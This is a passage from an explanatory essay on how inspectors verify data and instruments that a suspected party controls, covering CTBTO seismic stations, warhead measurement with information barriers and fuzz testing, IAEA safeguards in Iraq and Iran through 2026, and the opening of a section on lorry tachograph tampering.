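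CTBTO still trains station operators in these procedures. In April 2026 it held a course, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, on generating key pairs and requesting and installing certificates. The signatures now in use, an elliptic-curve version of the DSA, will eventually need a replacement that can withstand a quantum computer. Mukhortova's poster for a CTBTO conference compares signatures with shared-key authentication codes, which are faster and would withstand a quantum computer. However, only signatures can prove to an outsider who produced the data.

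### Unprotected seismic networks

Many seismic stations outside the treaty's network have none of these protections. The Seismological Society of America's *Tests Reveal Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Common Seismological Equipment* (2021) describes attacks on several brands of seismic and satellite-positioning instruments in their default settings. Michael Samios of the National Observatory of Athens and colleagues ran these tests after a security incident at one of their stations. They took some devices offline, obtained usernames and passwords, and intercepted data sent through SeedLink, a transmission protocol that many seismologists use. In a later laboratory experiment, not included in their published paper, they altered the waveforms in transit. The receiving system could have shown an earthquake that never happened or missed a real one.

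Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* contrasts these networks with CTBTO, which sends its data through encrypted connections. These connections protect the data only in transit. The digital signatures on treaty data also protect it in storage, and let anyone who reads it later verify it again.

The weakness of ordinary networks also matters to the treaty. *Putting the CTBT into practice* notes that governments may use their own sources of information and that other seismic networks can usefully supplement the official one. Someone who doubts a signed record from a treaty station would naturally compare it with one from a nearby university seismometer, whose data may be much easier to falsify.

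### The assumption of a sound sensor

Simmons assumes at the outset that a suitable data acquisition system exists and that the parties can cheat only by manipulating its data, for instance by forging, altering or resending them. His "complete technical solution" addresses only that kind of cheating. The monitor can't tell from the signatures whether the seismometer responds correctly to the ground, or whether the ground is moving for the reason the monitor supposes.

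A seismometer that recorded half the true movement would lower its station's estimate of an event's magnitude by about 0.3, since magnitude rises by one for each tenfold increase in amplitude. To guard against such errors, the centre can command a station to calibrate its instruments. In a CTBTO poster, Doury notes that the electrical self-calibration now in use has limitations, and lists on-site calibration of seismometers as a development priority.

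Even a perfectly calibrated seismometer responds to any vibration that reaches it. A host could run heavy machinery beside the station to drown out the tremor from a small nuclear test, and someone who wanted to provoke a false accusation could set off small charges nearby. Neither requires opening the vault, so the switch that detects openings would not be triggered, and every reading would still carry a valid signature.

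Sandia describes two factors in authenticating the monitoring system's data. The first is signatures and station security, and the second is geophysical analysis. Analysts watch each station's background noise for sudden changes and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. Waves from a real explosion reach each station at a time that depends on its distance from the source, whereas a small charge set off beside one seismometer may go undetected at the next station.

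Many primary stations are arrays, with seismometers spread over as much as 60 kilometres. Waves from a distant event cross an array in a pattern that shows their direction and speed. A host would have to shake the ground at every seismometer in the right order and with the right strength to imitate them. Imitating a large explosion would be even harder, because stations in other countries should also record it.

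A small explosion is easier to hide than a large one because the host has to drown out the signal only at the few stations close enough to detect it. Analysts might notice the extra noise, but roadworks or a mine could produce similar noise. The host could also interrupt the data and blame a fault. The CTBTO requires a station to deliver at least 98 per cent of its expected data, so a station could lose a week of data in a year and still meet the standard. Overlapping coverage is the main protection against both tactics, but it is weakest for the smallest explosions, which the fewest stations record.

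## Measuring warheads with an instrument both sides must trust

A host can let other governments read everything its seismic stations record, because ground motion reveals little about its weapons. But the radiation from a warhead reveals far more about them. The energies of the gamma rays show which isotopes of plutonium or uranium the warhead contains and in what proportions, and the neutrons help show how much plutonium there is. A measurement detailed enough to convince a monitor that a warhead is real could therefore also reveal how the host designs its weapons.

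The host also has a reason to cheat. It could secretly keep the real warhead or its plutonium by presenting a hoax object, which is built to pass the measurement without being what the host declares. So the monitor has to worry that someone has rigged the instrument to accept one.

### What New START inspectors could test

Treaties between Washington and Moscow have mostly avoided this problem. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) says the treaties concentrated on missiles and bombers, partly because it was hard to verify the dismantling of a warhead without leaking its design. New START, the last of these treaties, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, inspectors could visit a base at short notice up to ten times a year, choose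 a missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads, and nobody measured what was inside.

Radiation detectors had a narrower use. If the host declared that an object on a missile or bomber was not nuclear, it could use a neutron detector to prove it. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* sets out the test. The host's escorts count the background neutrons twice, at least 50 metres from the missile, and average the results. They add four times the square root of that average to get a limit, so a background of 100 counts gives a limit of 140. Then they count twice beside the object. If the average is no higher than the limit, the object is considered non-nuclear under the treaty. Since random counts typically vary by about their square root, a non-nuclear object would exceed the limit by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

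Sandia designed the equipment in the late 1980s to distinguish the missiles that an earlier treaty banned from those it allowed, according to Sandia Lab News. Where the monitor supplied the detectors, it brought as many as three sets to the point of entry. The host had up to eight hours to examine them and could partly dismantle them while the monitor watched. The sets then stayed in sealed containers. Arriving inspectors checked the containers, picked a set and tested it with a small neutron source. They accepted the detector if its sensitivity was within 15 per cent of the laboratory value.

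These inspections have ended. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two sides negotiated a successor. Trump wants a new agreement to include China, which has less reason to accept limits. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Lotz's *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (2026) found no arms reductions or timetable for negotiations in their declaration.

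### The information barrier

A treaty that limited warheads directly would need a more detailed measurement than a neutron count. The usual proposal is to put the instrument behind an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that takes in the full measurement and releases only an agreed answer. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, describe a typical design. The host places a closed container beside a germanium detector, which measures gamma-ray energies, and a set of neutron detectors. Electronics inside the barrier check whether the contents have the agreed properties, such as the presence of plutonium and a particular ratio of its isotopes. The monitor sees a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. If someone opens the system while a secret item is present, a watchdog circuit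 shuts it down and purges the data.

MacArthur (2000), in *Information Barriers*, says the barrier must keep the secrets in and assure the monitor that the light depends on the measurement. To protect the secrets, MacArthur recommends several moderately strong layers, so that no single failure releases anything. The monitor's assurance requires some way to look inside, so designers add an open mode, for use with unclassified material only, in which the monitor can inspect the electronics and see the numbers. American laboratories demonstrated systems of this kind to Russian audiences in 1999 and 2000.

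An instrument that displays only pass or fail could still leak the host's secrets. Hirsch, MacArthur and Whiteson (2001), in *A Vulnerability Assessment of a General Attribute Measurement System*, point out that it might transmit by radio, perhaps only after an inspector sends it a trigger. A sudden interruption could also release secret data, so the instrument should not be able to store any. The inspector's seals need checking too, in case they can set off a transmission. They conclude that the host is less exposed if it builds the instrument itself.

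That arrangement makes the monitor rely on equipment made by the party it suspects. The host might build in a "hidden switch", a secret function that makes the instrument pass a hoax. Pitts (2009), in *Challenge Measurements for Authentication*, argues that the information barrier makes such a switch harder to detect. If the monitor could see the whole gamma-ray spectrum, an analyst could look for signs of forgery, such as peaks at the wrong energies or counts that fluctuate too little. The barrier hides the spectrum, so a rigged instrument only has to turn on a green light instead of producing a convincing spectrum every time.

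The barrier helps the monitor somewhat because its shielding blocks signals from outside as well as inside, which makes it harder for the host to operate the switch by remote control. The switch could still respond to the time of day or to something in the radiation itself.

### Simple parts and known sources

The monitor can test the host's instrument on something whose contents the monitor already knows. Kouzes and Fuller suggest that the monitor first validate unclassified radioactive sources on its own equipment, then see whether the host's instrument gives the right answers for them. Recorded detector pulses can extend the test to materials that are not at the site.

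Such tests can find a badly designed or broken instrument, but Kouzes and Fuller warn that the tests can't reveal a hidden function that only a particular trigger activates. Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, in *Defining the Questions*, call complete functional testing the strongest form of authentication, if it is feasible. The two positions are compatible, because a complete test would have to include every condition that might activate a hidden function, and the monitor doesn't know which trigger the host chose.

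An instrument with fewer functions has fewer places to hide an unauthorized one. Kouzes and Fuller would accept an older, slower processor if it lacked unnecessary features, and they want little or no operating system. They also want the monitor to rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result with the software installed in the instrument. Red Pitaya's *Nuclear warhead verification* describes a simple information barrier, the IBX, with parts costing about $700. Its developers wanted experts from different fields to look for weaknesses in it. They also hoped it would support contests like the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers wrote innocent-looking but malicious code for an imaginary information barrier. Reading the source code is necessary, but it may not expose code that a skilled opponent has written to look innocent.

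### Choosing among identical copies

Since each side wants to be the last to handle the instrument, MacArthur and colleagues propose making several identical copies. The two sides design the instrument together, and the host certifies the copies. The monitor then chooses one at random for the measurement and at least one other to take home and dismantle. The remaining copies go into storage under joint seal. The host may still be the last to handle the working instrument alone, but it would have to rig it before knowing which copy the monitor will choose.

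The monitor has to dismantle a different copy of the instrument because the one that measured the warhead may contain classified information. Hauck and colleagues assume that no component that has recorded such information will leave the host country or go to the monitor for analysis.

Suppose there are ten copies and the host has rigged one. The monitor picks one at random for use and opens the other nine. The monitor misses the rigged copy only if it is the one in use, which has a 1 in 10 chance of happening. If the host has rigged all ten, the first copy the monitor opens will reveal the rigging. But opening nine instruments is expensive. The table gives the host's chance of getting a rigged copy into use without the monitor opening another rigged one.

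| Rigged copies out of ten | Monitor opens one | Monitor opens four | Monitor opens nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 11% | 0 |
| 5 | 28% | 2% | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the monitor opens only one copy, the host does best by rigging half the copies. If the host rigs just one, its chance of success is 1 in 10 however many copies the monitor opens, but its chance of being caught rises from 1 in 10 when the monitor opens one copy to 9 in 10 when it opens nine. The deterrent therefore depends mostly on the consequences of being caught.

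These odds assume that the examiners recognise a rigged copy when they open it. If the agreed design contains a flaw that only the host has noticed, all ten copies will have the flaw and still match the plans. Joint design gives the monitor a chance to find the flaw beforehand, but random selection does not help expose it.

The odds also assume that the choice is random and that nobody swaps the copies later. Hauck and colleagues consulted an organisational psychologist and research on stage magic, and found both assumptions doubtful. People often fail to notice a substitution when they are distracted, so a fire alarm or a birthday cake could give the host time to exchange a component. Hauck and colleagues advise sealing each component as soon as the monitor selects it. The host could also steer the choice by making one copy easier to reach and then putting the inspectors under time pressure.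 Throwing dice to choose the copy would address this problem.

### Testing the instrument with random settings

Under New START, inspectors mainly checked that a detector responded to a neutron source. In *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose a broader test that covers hardware and software at once. They adapted it from fuzz testing, in which programmers feed random inputs to a program to find hidden faults.

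The monitor first runs an instrument that it trusts through a long series of random settings and records the output. It keeps the settings secret and hands the instrument to the host, who examines it and could tamper with it. After the warhead measurement, the monitor gets the instrument back, repeats the series and compares the new output with the old. If nobody has tampered with the instrument, the two should match, apart from random variation from radioactive decay.

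Vavrek and colleagues tried this with a sodium iodide gamma-ray detector, a small computer and a weak caesium-137 source. They made 100 measurements of 30 seconds each while varying the detector's amplification, the length of its pulses and, in one experiment, the computer's clock. Each measurement produced a spectrum with 1,024 energy channels. To compare two spectra, they squared the difference between the two counts in each channel and divided the result by the sum of those counts. They then averaged the results over all the channels to get a score. A score near 1 means chance alone can explain the difference between the spectra.

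The first attack simulated a host that removes a tenth of the radioactive material from a weapon and knows that the inspection will take place between 2 and 3 p.m. During that hour, malicious code duplicated 10 per cent of the counts to make up for the missing material. The clock was set to random times between 1 and 4 p.m., so the code ran in about a third of the test measurements. No material was missing from the test source, so the added counts stood out. The score exceeded the alarm threshold of 2 in 38 of the 100 comparisons, but never did so with the untampered instrument.

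The second attack's code added or dropped counts to move the total closer to an expected value of about 9,580, without using the clock. A host could use this to disguise a hoax with too little material. But changing the detector settings also changed the total, and the code moved those totals toward the expected value too. The score exceeded the threshold in 70 of 100 comparisons.

Vavrek and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 4 for this experiment, probably because the detector's response had drifted with its surroundings. Even so, a score from the untampered instrument exceeded it once, at the start of the series. Because any score above the threshold raises an alarm under their rule, an honest host would have faced an accusation. They also ran each pair of series in the same room within a few hours, whereas months might separate the two in a real inspection.

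In both attacks, the malicious code replaced functions in a shared software library and left the measurement program unchanged. The test therefore found tampering that a hash of that program would have missed. But the test finds a hidden switch only if one of the random settings triggers it. If the first attack had worked for a single minute instead of an hour, 100 random clock times would have missed it about half the time. Testing with caesium would never trigger a switch that responded only to plutonium. Vavrek and colleagues suggest testing with plutonium and uranium sources, which are harder to bring to an inspection.

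The test is also hard to combine with an information barrier. A barrier may release only one to six bits, too few for a detailed comparison, and a secure instrument should have few settings to vary. If the host refuses to return equipment that has measured a warhead, the monitor must run the second series beforehand and then make sure nobody touches the instrument before the measurement. Vavrek and colleagues present the method as one tool among many, and their results support that claim but not a much stronger one.

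### Comparing a warhead with a genuine one

Padilla, in *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information*, sees the main obstacle as building an electronic information barrier that the monitor can authenticate. Some physicists have tried to avoid this obstacle by never recording the secret. They compare the candidate with a template, a measurement of a warhead of the same type that both sides accept as genuine. Using a template also makes cheating harder. A host can design a hoax to fit a short list of agreed properties, but a hoax that must match a real warhead in every measured respect may need to be nearly a real warhead.

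Engel and Danagoulian's scheme passes a beam of neutrons through an object. Each isotope absorbs neutrons most strongly at its own set of energies, so the energies missing from the beam afterward depend on which isotopes the object contains. The detector measures each neutron's energy by its time of flight, since lower-energy neutrons arrive later.

To hide the warhead's design, the host puts a filter it has made in the beam and keeps the filter's contents secret. If 12 per cent of the neutrons at some energy get through, the monitor can't tell whether the warhead passed 30 per cent and the filter 40 per cent of those, or the warhead 60 per cent and the filter 20. The same filter stays in place when the candidate replaces the template object, so a different result means a different object. The monitor still learns that the warhead lets through at least 12 per cent, because the filter can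 only remove neutrons.

A hoax could have the right thickness of each material along the beam at one angle but the wrong shape. The monitor therefore repeats the comparison at angles chosen at random during the inspection, too late for the host to build a hoax that would pass at those angles. The host supplies a new filter for each angle, because otherwise the monitor could compare measurements from different angles and learn about the design.

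Engel and Danagoulian had no plutonium, so they used molybdenum to stand for plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons material, and tungsten for plutonium-240. Their "genuine" object was a cylinder of 90 per cent molybdenum and 10 per cent tungsten. Two hoaxes of the same shape had 50 and 90 per cent tungsten, and measurements of about five minutes each exposed both beyond reasonable doubt. A third hoax was a box with the right materials in the right thicknesses. It matched the cylinder from the front, but measurements at 45 and 90 degrees exposed it. An exact copy of the cylinder passed at all three angles.

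The experiment shows that the comparison works for large differences. The researchers describe a hoax made of plutonium from power reactors as a realistic threat, but it would contain about 40 per cent plutonium-240, a slightly smaller change than any they tested. They also leave open whether a mixture of other elements could imitate plutonium. The method suits only the bare plutonium core, because a warhead's explosive would cut the neutron beam by a factor of about a thousand. Someone therefore has to dismantle the weapon first, while both sides watch to make sure that the core being tested is the one that came out.

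A design by Philippe and colleagues leaks less information. It is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts for a genuine warhead to bring it to a fixed total. If the total is 1,000, the host preloads 700 counts where the warhead will add 300, and 400 where it will add 600. Every detector then ends at 1,000, apart from random variation, whatever the warhead's design. The host could preload a set of detectors to suit a hoax, so the monitor decides at random which set to use with the template object and which with the candidate. A set made for a hoax has an even chance of being used on the genuine template, where it would give the wrong totals. Engel and Danagoulian say this approach protects secrets best but is weaker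 against hoaxes made of the wrong isotopes, because fast neutrons interact with different nuclei in similar ways.

Both schemes show only that two objects match. If the template object is a hoax, every identical hoax will pass, and the real warheads will fail. Neither scheme can correct this mistake, so the monitor needs some other reason to believe that the template is genuine.

Engel and Danagoulian would take the template warhead from a missile base. Inspectors would arrive unannounced and pick a weapon at random from those on duty, and both sides would escort it under seal to the dismantlement site. The two researchers argue that a country keeps real warheads on missiles it may have to fire. If one in twenty were fake, the inspectors would have a 5 per cent chance of choosing a fake template, and the host could raise that chance only by disarming more of its own missiles. Inspectors would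 have no such assurance about a warhead from a storehouse. Since New START expired, however, American and Russian inspectors have had no treaty right to visit each other's missile bases.

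## Nuclear inspections in Iraq and Iran

IAEA inspectors still have a treaty right of entry, but to civilian nuclear plants, not missile bases. States without nuclear weapons that join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) promise not to acquire any, and each signs a safeguards agreement that lets the agency check its nuclear material. Iraq and Iran both did. In Iraq, inspectors checked the declared material while a secret programme went on in buildings they never entered. In Iran, they lost access to most of the declared material in June 2025.

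### Checking a declaration

A state tells the agency what nuclear facilities it has, describes their design and reports how much uranium and plutonium each one holds. The operator keeps accounts for this material much as a shop does for its stock:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero even in an honest plant, because measurements have errors and some material sticks in the pipes. If a plant processes 10 tonnes a year with an overall error of 0.3 per cent, a discrepancy of 30 kilograms would be unremarkable. But the IAEA's yardstick for a bomb is only 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. (Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share from the natural 0.7 per cent.)

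Inspectors therefore compare the accounts with the plant's operating records, count the containers and measure the contents of some. They also check the building against its declared design, because an undeclared pipe could carry material around the measuring points. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras.

Inspectors come more often when a state could turn the material into a weapon more quickly. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, the agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month. It allows three months for the same materials in spent fuel, which need chemical separation first, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

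### Choosing a sample

Measuring every container in a large store would take too long, so inspectors choose a random sample. A standard rule gives its size:

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*d*))

Here *N* is the number of containers in the store and *n* is the number to check. *d* is how many containers someone would have to open to take enough material to matter, and *β* is the highest acceptable chance that the sample misses every opened container.

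If inspectors check *n* of *N* containers, the chance that they miss any given opened container is 1 − *n*/*N*. The chance that they miss all *d* opened containers is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting that equal to *β* and solving for *n* gives the rule.

Suppose a diversion would mean opening 5 of a store's 100 containers, and the agency accepts a 5 per cent chance of missing all 5. The fifth root of 0.05 is about 0.549, so inspectors should check 100 × (1 − 0.549), or about 45. The rule is an approximation, but it gives the right number here because the exact chance of missing all 5 is 4.6 per cent with 45 checks and 5.1 per cent with 44.

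If one container held enough for a bomb, inspectors would have to check 95 of the 100. Instead of emptying a few containers, an operator could take a tenth of the contents from each of 50. Six checks would very likely include at least one of those, but only an accurate measurement would reveal the shortage. Inspectors therefore combine quick checks on many containers with slower, more precise ones on a few.

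The calculation fails if the operator can predict which containers inspectors will choose, or can move material from a container they have finished with to one they are about to check. It also takes *N* from the state's declaration, so containers and factories that the state never declared cannot be in the sample.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq's safeguards agreement came into force in 1972. The country's most sensitive declared material was research-reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, some of it highly enriched. Inspectors came about twice a year, checked the fuel and found it in order. They did not enter most of the other buildings on the site, because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them.

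Some of those buildings housed work on a secret enrichment programme. Iraq's main method was electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions and the lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve. Iraq began building larger plants for this at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat without telling the agency. It left the plants' uranium out of its declared accounts, so the accounts could still balance.

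The agency's agreement with Iraq covered all the country's peaceful nuclear material, declared or not, and allowed special inspections at other locations. But the agency had never used them to search for hidden plants. It would have needed a reason to choose a particular building, and routine visits to the declared fuel were unlikely to provide one.

The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991. The United Nations Security Council then gave inspectors much wider powers, including access to undeclared sites. In June 1991, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as an inspection team photographed lorries taking away separation equipment. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work the following month.

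Inspectors also learned that Iraq had planned to divert the declared fuel. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium and make a bomb. An inspection that November found the fuel still in place, and the bombing of January 1991 stopped the work. With visits six months apart, Iraq might have had time to process much of the fuel before anyone noticed it was missing. More frequent visits would have reduced that risk but not revealed Tarmiya.

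### Correct and complete declarations

Safeguards staff call a declaration correct if the items on it are as the state describes them, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Iraq declared its reactor fuel correctly, but its declaration of its nuclear programme was far from complete.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can choose to sign. A state that applies it has to report on much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can visit other places to resolve a question. They can also wipe surfaces with cloth and have a laboratory check the cloth for microscopic uranium particles, which are hard to clean away.

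Inspectors used these powers to visit three locations in Iran in 2019 and 2020, according to *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025). Samples indicated that nuclear material and contaminated equipment had been there, although the work had ended in the early 2000s. The agency judged Iran's explanations not technically credible, but it found no credible signs of a current, organised weapons programme.

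Completeness is much harder to establish than correctness. There is no full list of possible hiding places to sample at random, so nobody can calculate the chance of missing one. The agency has to judge from a combination of swabs, satellite images, trade records and information from other governments, and it has fewer of these sources without the Additional Protocol. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) concludes that the agency can't give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material until Iran applies the protocol again.

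### Recordings that stayed in Iran

Under a 2015 deal with six powers and the European Union, Iran limited its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. It also accepted extra monitoring, including surveillance of the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The United States withdrew in May 2018. Iran abandoned its commitments in stages from May 2019 and stopped carrying them out altogether on 23 February 2021.

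Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants. For the centrifuge workshops, *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022) describes a compromise in which the agency's cameras kept running but Iran kept the recordings, which it would hand over if the parties restored the deal. From September 2021, the agency and Iran each put a seal on the stored recordings. The parties never restored the deal, so the agency had no chance to view the recordings, however good the seals were.

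A recording can be lost before inspectors read it, as a dispute over a workshop in Karaj showed. On 23 June 2021 an apparent sabotage attack damaged the building, and Iran blamed Israel. Iran took down the agency's four cameras and did not let inspectors examine them until 4 September. According to Bloomberg (2021), one camera was destroyed, another was severely damaged and two appeared intact. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing.

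Iran's atomic energy organisation said the sabotage had destroyed the records. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, doubted that the storage unit had simply vanished. An explosion that wrecks a camera could also wreck its memory, but Iran had held the remains for ten weeks by the time inspectors saw them. Mohammad Eslami, the head of the Iranian organisation, gave another reason for removing the cameras, calling them unnecessary because the other parties were not keeping to the deal (Karimi and Debre, 2021, *Iran's Nuclear Chief Admits Removal Of Damaged IAEA Cameras*). Nothing published since has settled what happened to the storage unit.

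The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) records that inspectors came to Karaj on 26 September to install new cameras, but Iran turned them away. Masterson cites a newspaper report that the workshop had restarted in August and had made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges by mid-November. Tamper evidence can only show that equipment has been interfered with, so the agency knew its cameras were gone but couldn't tell what the workshop was making or where the parts went.

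Iran, for its part, suggested that a foreign power might have hacked the cameras to help the attackers. Grossi replied that nobody could tamper with them, a claim that Johnston's team at Los Alamos would not have made for any seal. In December the two sides agreed that Iranian security and judicial officials could examine a sample camera while inspectors watched, according to the IAEA's later report in the same series. Iran wanted the monitor's device certified before accepting it, as a host country does when its warheads are inspected.

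The replacement cameras lasted less than six months. On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board censured Iran for failing to explain nuclear material at three undeclared sites. The next day, Grossi announced that Iran had begun to remove 27 cameras (Gambrell, 2022, *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal*). Iran regarded the monitoring as a voluntary gesture of goodwill. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Iran's foreign ministry called the board's resolution hasty and unbalanced and said it relied on fake information from Israel.

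The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says the agency can never restore its continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges and their main parts, or about its heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. Inspectors can recount fuel after a camera fails, but they can't recount centrifuges that have left a workshop for an unknown destination. Iran could have used some of those centrifuges to equip a secret enrichment plant while inspectors kept confirming its declarations about the known plants.

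### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

Inspectors were at the Fordow enrichment plant on 10 June 2025 and at a pilot plant in Natanz the day after. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency arranged to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and they ended two days later. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) shows that in November 2026 the agency still did not know the Isfahan plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material.

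The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the bombing started. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, and the agency estimated the other 8 from Iran's declarations and the plants' past output. Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, but most of the enrichment work is done by 60. By the IAEA's yardstick, this stock would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to Murphy (2026), *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

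Nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence where the uranium is. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and material. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

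Inspectors regained some access that autumn. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September, and by November inspectors had visited many of the sites that had not been attacked. The bombed sites remained closed to them. On 20 November the board passed another resolution on Iran, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

The agency resorted to commercial satellite images. In early February 2026 these showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The images couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency asked to check the tunnels, and Iran replied that they had come under illegal attack. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped.

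Since then, inspectors have visited only the nuclear power station at Bushehr. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026 to end the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead. Fighting broke out again within weeks.

### Iran's case and the agency's

Iran denies that it has suspended its obligations. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), its ambassador to the agency, argues that the attacks have made them impossible to fulfil. International treaty law recognises impossibility and a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for suspending an obligation. Najafi adds that the agency stopped inspecting first, for safety reasons, and that the attackers are responsible for the loss of continuity of knowledge. Najafi also says that the agency has never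 reported the diversion of even a gram of nuclear material.

In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) also says Iran complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran asked the agency to keep what it knows confidential. The concern is understandable, because an inspector's record of where the uranium is would also help someone choose targets.

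The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but says Iran can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. At the board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany cited Grossi's view that no technical reason now prevents inspectors from reaching the damaged sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the four countries accused Iran of stonewalling.

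Iran's argument is strongest for the bombed sites while fighting continues. It is weaker for the undamaged sites, which inspectors had visited the previous autumn, and it doesn't explain why Iran has sent no report on its uranium, since a report would not require anyone to enter a tunnel. The agency has never reported a diversion or shown that one occurred, but this proves little about a period when it could not inspect. An honest government that feared another attack and a dishonest one that was hiding uranium could both keep inspectors out, and the agency would have difficulty telling them apart.

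### Who can respond

Even clear evidence of a breach would need someone to act on it. The IAEA can't impose penalties. Its board can report a state to the Security Council, and it reported Iran on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The formal ground was Iran's failure to explain the old uranium traces, rather than the missing stockpile. The Council could impose sanctions, but Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any measure. In 1991 the Council agreed to intrusive inspections of Iraq, which had just lost a war and could hardly refuse.

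### Rebuilding the record

If inspectors return, they will have earlier records to work from. Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the agency, notes that these date from shortly before the attacks and include an accurate count of tagged uranium cylinders at each level of enrichment. Intact seals would also help, but anyone in Iran who wanted to defeat them has had about a year and a half to do it, so inspectors would be wise to measure the uranium as well.

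Rauf estimates that the most highly enriched uranium would fit in 16 or more small cylinders. If there are 16 and they hold equal amounts, any two contain about 33 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the agency considers enough for a bomb. Sampling would save little work, since inspectors would have to measure 12 of the 16 to cut the chance of missing both of two emptied cylinders to 5 per cent.

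Inspectors may not be able to find all 16 cylinders. Rauf warns of unexploded bombs, collapsed buildings and uranium that the strikes may have scattered. If Iran handed over 14 cylinders and said that the other two lay under the rubble, inspectors might have to dig for months to check that claim.

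## Lorry tachographs, signing cameras and diesel emissions tests

European traffic police have the access that nuclear inspectors in Iran lack. They can stop a lorry, examine its recording equipment and prosecute anyone who has tampered with it. Drivers have still managed to record driving time as rest, even though the equipment's cryptography worked as designed. Signed photographs and official car tests have failed in related ways, also without anyone having to break a code.

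### How the tachograph works

A tachograph records when a lorry moves and how fast, so that police can check whether the driver has taken the legally required breaks. *Monitoring and Metering* (2020), a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, attributes about 20 per cent of British road accidents to drivers falling asleep and 3 per cent to drunkenness. The hosts are the driver and the haulage company, who may want to hide some of the driving. The monitor is the inspector who reads the record.

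Older tachographs drew the lorry's speed on a waxed paper chart. Since 2006, new lorries have had digital tachographs. A motion sensor on the gearbox sends electrical pulses to a vehicle unit in the cab. The unit can hold a year's history, and the driver's smartcard holds 28 days of driving hours. Files copied from the unit carry a digital signature.

With the later paper-chart tachographs, some drivers used a device hidden in the cable between the sensor and the unit to drop some of the pulses at the press of a button. Police who caught such a lorry speeding struggled to get a conviction, because a sealed and apparently well-calibrated tachograph contradicted their radar. The European Union therefore required digital tachographs to encrypt the pulses.

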